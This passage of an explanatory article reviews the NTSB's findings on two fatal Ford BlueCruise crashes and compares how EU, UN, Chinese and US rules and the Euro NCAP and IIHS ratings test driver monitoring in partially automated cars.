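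AttenD would have classed the driver as distracted 2.3 seconds before impact, which might still have been too late. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after short looks inside the car, and 2 seconds after looks of more than 1.6 seconds. With either response time, he would have had less than a second left to brake or swerve. Limiting single glances to three seconds instead of five could have helped, because the second alert would have come at least 10 seconds before impact, when the Honda was in view.

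In laboratory research that NTSB cites, people who watched video clips of less than half a second detected most obvious road hazards when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of the clips did, people missed 57% of the hazards, and a stopped car on a nearly empty highway is much rarer than that.

The driver also had to see that the Honda wasn't moving. The NTSB thinks the main clue would have been how fast it appeared to grow. During the look that began 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda's apparent width grew by only about an eighth. During the next look it grew by a third, but he turned back to the screen when the Honda was 40 meters away.

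The driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford, perhaps sincerely, that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars and cause needless braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on, but it did not detect a hazard. An owner whose car had often slowed for moving traffic could easily have expected it to stop for the Honda too, but there is no direct evidence that this driver relied on that.

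### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

The driver had been using hands-free mode for about a minute when the car alerted her for looking away, 26 seconds before impact. Three seconds later, the camera detected her eyes on the road. For the last five seconds before impact, it classified her as looking through the windshield, and the monitor rated her attentive with high confidence.

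The camera also took one photograph, two seconds before impact. It shows her left hand holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators couldn't examine the phone for other activity.

Investigators then tested the monitor in a parked Mach-E. A driver held a phone at the top of the wheel, first sideways and then upright, and looked at it. Both times, the monitor classified him as looking through the windshield. The camera faced the driver from below the top of the wheel, so it couldn't show that the phone was blocking his view. The test involved only one driver in one car, but it shows that the monitor could miss a driver looking at a phone held there.

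Alcohol makes the crash harder to interpret. NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but the level didn't show when she had used it. She may have been looking at the phone, or looking at the road but too impaired to respond. She may also have expected the car to brake.

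It is also unclear how long she could have seen the Elantra. The shape of the road would have let her see it for about 5 seconds at her speed, or 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. But a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them until shortly before impact. If so, the event resembled the one on Volvo's test track, and even a driver watching the road might have crashed.

The Ford's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and at the lowest confidence level. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

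### What NTSB concluded

NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the phone, and alcohol, whose effects cannabis may have worsened. NTSB attributed the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on the automation.

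The evidence for overreliance is weaker than the evidence for distraction. NTSB interviewed neither driver and inferred overreliance mainly from their behavior. People also look at navigation screens and phones when they drive by hand. However, few would knowingly look at the road for only one second in five while steering at 75 mph, so some reliance on the automation is plausible.

In San Antonio, NTSB also listed the Honda's position in the lane and the car's failure to detect the Honda as contributing causes. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of about 0.33 g/dL, and NTSB thinks this may be why he had stopped there. In Philadelphia, NTSB listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

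Ford offered a form of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to go as much as 20 mph above the limit. The Mach-E in Philadelphia was going 27 mph over the limit, so the NTSB inferred that this feature was off. Even with it on, the driver could have gone through the work zone at 65 mph.

NTSB found that a timer that resets after brief looks at the road does not effectively counter distraction. It also found that the monitor's blind spot would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use a phone without triggering an alert. Still, NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a wheel sensor an improvement on wheel sensors alone.

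The investigation also showed that carmakers may know little about such crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have stored images and sensor data from the road ahead recorded nothing about the crash.

### What NTSB recommended

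NTSB can't order changes, but it made six new recommendations. Two of them ask Ford to change its new vehicles:

- The monitor should warn drivers about short distractions that add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to keep looks away short.
- BlueCruise should work only with automatic emergency braking on, and its speed control should limit speeding according to traffic, road conditions and what the system can handle.

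NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also wants these cars to record how the automation and its alerts were working before a crash, and to automatically notify the manufacturer of a serious crash. In its sixth recommendation, NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation, including maximum speeds.

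The recommendations to Ford don't cover the cars it has already sold, though Ford could presumably change the timer in many of them with a software update. The phone problem may be harder to fix because it results partly from the camera's position.

### What Ford and the regulator have done

In a statement included in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford says the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." Ford calls alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promises to consider the recommendations seriously.

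The first claim is compatible with NTSB's criticism, because the monitor worked as Ford designed it and the problem was the design. The second is only partly fair. In the San Antonio crash, the man who was hit had alcohol in his blood. Police found no signs of intoxication in the driver who hit him, though there is no record that the driver's blood was tested.

NHTSA was already investigating BlueCruise when NTSB announced its findings, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

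At the time of the crashes, owners could stop sharing data with Ford and keep BlueCruise. *Couper tout partage de données avec Ford coupe aussi BlueCruise* (Delorme, 2026) reports that owners who refuse all data sharing now lose it. This could help Ford learn about crashes sooner, but only if the cars transmit the right information. In both 2024 crashes, the cars were already sending Ford some data.

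In December 2026, Ford also announced a second generation of BlueCruise. It will handle highway interchanges and merges under the driver's supervision, Levin writes in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*. If the new version needs help less often, monitoring its drivers well will matter more.

### How much can two crashes prove?

One crash is enough to show that a driver can satisfy the monitor without watching the road well enough to drive safely. The San Antonio crash is the better example because the gaze record is detailed and there was no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking. In Philadelphia, a perfect monitor might have gotten the driver to look at the road, but she might still not have been sober enough to respond.

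Investigators examined only trips that ended in crashes, so the crashes don't show how dangerous it is to alternate between looking at a screen and the road. Many other drivers may do the same every day without coming upon a stopped car. Ford could find out how common this is by saving five-second gaze records at random moments during ordinary driving. If the San Antonio pattern were much more common before crashes than at similar times and places without a crash, that would be good evidence that it raises the risk.

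The crashes also don't show how many others the monitor prevented. Its alerts got the San Antonio driver to look up at least twice, and on other trips a look like that may have been enough to avoid a crash. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers reached that total in five years. By the end of 2025, Ford had told NHTSA of three fatal crashes involving its partial automation, including these two.

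Dividing the miles by the crashes would give a misleading rate. The crash reports are probably incomplete and cover driving with hands on the wheel, while the miles include most of 2026. Hands-free mode also works only on highways with entrance and exit ramps, and these highways are safer than most roads. Even an accurate rate would reflect the combined effect of the car, the driver and the monitor. Ford would have to run a randomized test of different monitoring rules to isolate the monitor's effect.

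## What do laws and safety ratings now require?

No US regulation limits how long a driver using partial automation may look away, so Ford chose the five-second timer in its cars itself. Elsewhere, the European Union requires a distraction warning in every new car, a United Nations regulation sets conditions for partial automation, and China's own standard takes effect in January 2027. Two safety-rating programs, Euro NCAP and IIHS, also test driver monitoring, but carmakers can legally sell cars that they rate poorly.

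### The European distraction warning

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers ordinary driving. It requires a warning but does not limit automation. The requirement has applied to new types of vehicle since July 7, 2024, and to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 7, 2026.

The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). They divide the driver's surroundings into three areas, as seen from a standard eye position:

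- Area 1 is the roof and everything in the vehicle more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 is the windshield and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 is whatever else lies below a plane that slopes down from the eyes at 30 degrees.

A car has to warn the driver only about looks into area 3, though carmakers may include parts of the other two areas. A point on a screen 70 cm in front of the driver's eyes falls in area 3 only if it is at least 40 cm below eye level. A driver can therefore look at a high-mounted navigation screen for any length of time without the car having to warn them. The phone near the top of the steering wheel in Philadelphia would probably have been outside area 3 too.

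At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked into area 3 for 3.5 seconds. From 20 to 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. A car can therefore travel 82 meters before the warning at 49 km/h, but only 49 meters at 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, it travels 126 meters. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the driver harder to track.

The rule does not cover repeated short looks. The timer has to ignore very brief interruptions, but the carmaker decides how brief and can set the limit as low as 0.05 seconds. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen, none longer than 1.6 seconds, would not have triggered a warning. The Commission says it limited the rule to long looks because the technology was immature and drivers vary so much. It plans to adopt requirements on intermittent distraction by July 2027 and is studying mental distraction.

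The warning combines a light or message with a sound or vibration, and it may get stronger until the driver looks up. The car does not have to slow down. Drivers can switch off the warning, the whole system or both, depending on what the carmaker allows, but everything comes back on the next time the car starts. The system may also switch itself off while partial automation with its own "appropriate" monitoring is active, so the rule may have no effect for someone using a system like BlueCruise.

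To approve a vehicle, testers have a driver look at up to 14 places, such as a knee, the glove box and the central screen, at a lower and a higher speed. If the car gives no warning, the driver repeats the look up to twice, and the car fails only if it misses all three. A system that randomly missed one look in ten would have a 97% chance of passing at all 14 places and both speeds. The test driver can have glasses, a hat, a mask or a beard only if the carmaker agrees, but the carmaker must submit evidence that the system works for a representative range of drivers.

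This test includes no hazard, and testers may simulate the car's speed. They measure whether the car reacts to where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver then responds to the road.

Other countries can now adopt much the same rule. The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation based on the original by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

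### The United Nations rule for partial automation

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, sets conditions for approving partial automation. The EU accepts approvals under UN vehicle regulations, while the United States and China have their own regulatory systems. Carmakers can still get approval for some simpler steering assistance under an older UN regulation.

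Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away and never looks back should experience this sequence:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Shown a message to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 s | Made the request stronger |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control immediately |
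| 18 s | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 meters in those 18 seconds. The original version also requires the car to prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching.

This rule is stricter than the EU's distraction warning in one way: it counts looking at the instrument panel as looking away. It resembles Ford's timer in that a look at the road can count as renewed attention after 0.2 seconds. However, carmakers must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look at the road each time. The regulation sets no limit on those looks, so the protection depends on what each carmaker proposes and the approval authority accepts.

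If a driver's inattention makes the car start more than one emergency stop, the car must keep the automation off for the rest of the trip. This lockout is more lenient than the one in the month-long Autopilot study, where Tesla drivers lost the system after one forced slowdown.

Regulation 171 comes closer than the EU warning requirement to addressing what happens when automation fails. Carmakers must ensure that drivers can control the car after a failure, and authorities assess the system through audits, track tests and drives on public roads. Carmakers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale. But the regulation doesn't set a minimum share of ordinary drivers who must avoid an obstacle that the automation has missed.

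One provision may encourage late responses like those in the Leeds simulator. If the driver brakes harder than the car is braking, the automation must stop controlling the speed until the driver switches it on again, which gives drivers a reason to put off braking. The rule also prevents the car from speeding up unexpectedly after a driver brakes for a good reason, so regulators would have to weigh that danger against the danger of late braking.

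UNECE has since allowed the automation to do more. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), from the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), describes amendments that let cars overtake without asking the driver first, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. Governments adopted these amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments also strengthen the requirements for monitoring drivers.

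At a meeting in January, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions of the rule had been safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the official in charge of the drafting replied that each new version added uses for the automation and was not meant to correct safety problems. The reply explains why the rule keeps changing, but it isn't evidence that drivers supervise these systems well.

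A further amendment was due for a vote in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), the first draft would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble highways.

ETSC objects that the main remaining safeguard checks that the driver is looking ahead, which does not guarantee that the driver is ready to act. Volvo's experiments strongly support this objection but give little reason to think a hands-on rule would solve the problem.

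### China's standard

In July 2026, China announced a mandatory standard for partial automation, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers systems that keep to a single lane, can change lanes or follow a navigation route. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have partial automation, so the standard will affect most of the market.

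The April 2026 draft required cars to monitor the driver and included a stricter lockout than the UN rule. According to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), a car would have to refuse to reactivate the automation for a set time after a single emergency response to an inattentive driver, or after the driver had taken their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road too many times. Drivers who repeatedly triggered the early reminders, as the Autopilot drivers did, would therefore temporarily lose the automation.

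The standard also sets requirements for user instructions and training. Testers will evaluate each system on a track and on public roads and review the carmaker's documents. Li (2026), in *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%*, describes the standard as stricter than international rules. It has not yet taken effect, so nobody will know for some time whether it works better.

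### The United States

In the United States, carmakers can sell partial automation without prior approval, and no federal rule requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes. A 2021 law required the Department of Transportation to study driver monitoring and write a rule if it found one necessary. In 2026, the NTSB was still asking NHTSA for such a rule. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving partial automation, and NHTSA can investigate those crashes and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

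The largest test of this approach began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA had investigated crashes involving Autopilot and was concerned that the system did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts.

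In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate, after learning of crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Even a good monitor would not prevent every crash, so these crashes don't prove that the update had no effect. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, for similar drivers and roads.

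Tesla has since made more use of the camera that faces the driver. In 2024, its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), stopped regularly prompting drivers to touch the wheel when the camera detected that they were watching the road. This removed a test that drivers could pass by nudging the wheel with a knee. But in December 2025, Elon Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most states ban texting while driving. Letting traffic determine when drivers may text makes sense only if the car can recognize when it will need help, and it can't do that if its sensors have missed an obstacle.

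### What the safety ratings test

Driver monitoring was worth 2 points in Euro NCAP's star rating before 2026 and is now worth 25, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers much that the EU warning leaves out. A single look away counts as distraction after 3 to 4 seconds, even if it is at a passenger's face or out of a side window. Shorter looks also count when they add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, although carmakers may propose another method. Cars can also earn points for detecting a phone on the driver's lap, near the top of the steering wheel or in front of part of the windshield.

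In San Antonio, the driver's two looks of at least five seconds fell within about 26 seconds of each other, so their combined time would have reached the 10-second limit by 8 seconds before impact. Ford's timer also gave an alert at that moment but then reset. A car that kept a running total could have treated the driver as distracted until he had watched the road for long enough.

Of the 15 points available for distraction, 5.5 are for warning the driver and 9.5 are for making the collision warning, emergency braking or lane support act sooner when the driver is distracted. Testers check for the earlier response by having a driver look away as the car approaches a dummy vehicle, and comparing the car's timing with a run in which the driver watched the road.

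Earlier braking can help a driver who looks up but doesn't understand the scene, which a reminder cannot do. But it would not have helped in San Antonio, because the car's emergency braking never detected the Honda. Euro NCAP also allows cars with these earlier interventions to let drivers silence distraction warnings for the rest of a trip after acknowledging the first one. Some drivers may then look away more because they rely on the car to brake.

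Euro NCAP requires driver monitoring to work for people aged 16 to 80 of all skin colors, including those wearing clear glasses or a face mask. If dark sunglasses or a hat prevent the system from monitoring the driver, it must alert the driver within ten seconds. After the on-road evaluation, Euro NCAP may withhold the points if drivers would find the system seriously annoying.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades partial automation separately. Testers score how much the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and part of the grade uses the lower score. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60 for that part, so its maker can't raise it by improving the automation alone.

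Monitoring accounts for only 25 of the 100 engagement points. The rest depend on factors such as the system's name, with points lost if it contains "auto" or "pilot", and whether the driver can steer around a pothole without struggling against the steering assistance or switching it off. But a car that offers partial automation and scores less than half of the 25 monitoring points also loses all its driver monitoring points in the star rating. Carmakers can earn extra points for locking the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip after three distractions within 30 minutes.

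This protocol includes a test of failures that the automation should detect. Testers cover a camera or radar and check whether the automation switches off within two minutes and explains why. The test is useful, but it doesn't show whether a driver would notice a sensing problem that the automation failed to detect.

For partial automation, IIHS rates only the safeguards. Its first ratings, in March 2024, covered 14 systems and rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Work* (2024). IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* says that a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands to earn a good rating. It also says that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

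IIHS's timing requirements are looser than Euro NCAP's. IIHS expects two kinds of alert within 15 seconds of the driver looking away. Seven systems did not meet this requirement, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. By 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down. In San Antonio, the Honda was visible for only about 12 seconds, so a driver who looked away just before it came into view could have hit it before the second kind of alert was due.

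Quartz's *Most automated driving systems are lousy at making sure* reports that no system met all the IIHS driver-monitoring requirements, but that Ford's came close. The ratings appeared nine days after the Philadelphia crash. A monitor can evidently do comparatively well in such a test and still count a fifth-of-a-second glance at the road as renewed attention.

| | Legally binding? | Alert after one long look away | What testers mainly check |
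|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Yes | 3.5 s, or 6 s below 50 km/h | Whether the car warns a driver looking at set places |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, for systems approved under it | 5 s | How the car monitors drivers, and whether they can control failures |
| Euro NCAP star rating | No | 3 to 4 s | Whether the car warns the driver and acts sooner in an emergency |
| IIHS safeguard rating | No | Two kinds of alert within 15 s | Monitoring, alerts and emergency procedures |

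### The case for requiring monitoring

The best argument for requiring driver monitoring is that the buyer does not bear all the risk. None of the three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes was using BlueCruise. If monitoring were voluntary, drivers who often look away could also choose cars that don't warn them about it.

The European Commission estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe, and cites an NHTSA estimate of 16% of fatal crashes in the United States. A perfect solution might prevent that share of crashes, but a warning would probably prevent fewer, because many distracted drivers are talking, daydreaming or looking away for less than 3.5 seconds.

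The EU forecasts that its 2019 vehicle safety law will save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. The forecast comes from a model that combined crash statistics with assumptions about how well each safety feature would work. It covers a whole package of features, including emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, so it is weak evidence about distraction warnings in particular.

#### Privacy

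Many people dislike having a camera pointed at their face whenever they drive, and the EU rule partly addresses this objection. The distraction warning may use a camera but may not identify the person, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work. The 2019 law also requires the car to delete the data immediately after processing and to keep it from third parties.

These limits apply only to the warning system. If the car also uses the same camera for facial recognition to adjust the seat, for example, only general data protection law limits that use. Drivers can't easily check what data leaves the car, so the protection depends on regulators inspecting the software.

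Strict deletion has a drawback too, because without saved gaze data the NTSB could not have reconstructed the San Antonio crash in such detail. A reasonable compromise would be to save gaze directions but not images for a short period before a serious crash, though investigators in Philadelphia also needed the photograph.

#### False alarms

The EU approval test does little to prevent unnecessary alerts, because a car can fail only if it does not detect distraction. The rule requires carmakers to design the system to minimize false alarms, but it sets no limit on them.

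Still, many of the false alarms that drivers complain about are not required by law. For example, two of the cars in the What Car? test gave an alert when the driver glanced sideways before a maneuver, which the EU rule does not require. Carmakers may add such alerts to earn rating points, or their systems may misjudge where the driver is looking. If Euro NCAP uses its power to withhold points, that is a better remedy than weakening the law.

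#### Cost

Buyers ultimately pay for the camera and software. If these add €50 to the price of a car, equipping 10 million cars would cost €500 million. If society is willing to pay €3.5 million to prevent a death, the warnings would have to prevent about 140 deaths over the cars' lifetimes to justify that cost, not counting injuries.

That is a low threshold. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If one year's new cars are eventually involved in about that many deaths, and distraction causes 10% of them, the warnings would need to prevent 7% of the distraction deaths to meet it. They may well do so, but there is no good evidence yet, so the mandate is a reasonable bet on a cheap device.

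### A test with ordinary drivers

None of these rules or ratings requires a test in which ordinary drivers, after a period of reliable automation, meet an obstacle that the car has missed. Volvo's researchers have shown that such a test can be run on a track with an inflatable car.

Such a test could be fairly small. If 29 drivers faced the obstacle and none hit it, a regulator could be 95% confident that the true crash rate in that situation was below about 10%. A system with the 28% crash rate in Volvo's experiments would have almost no chance of passing. However, a system with a 2% crash rate would still fail 44% of the time, so regulators would do better to test more people and allow a few crashes.

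Carmakers might design their systems for the one obstacle in the test. Euro NCAP has the same problem with its existing tests and, Auto Express reports, will now vary the scenarios to make designing for the test harder. A regulator could likewise choose the obstacle, the place and the length of the drive without telling the carmaker in advance. Drivers would still know they were in an experiment, so they might crash less often than on real roads. A system that still failed would be hard to defend, even if its camera had correctly recorded that every driver was looking ahead.
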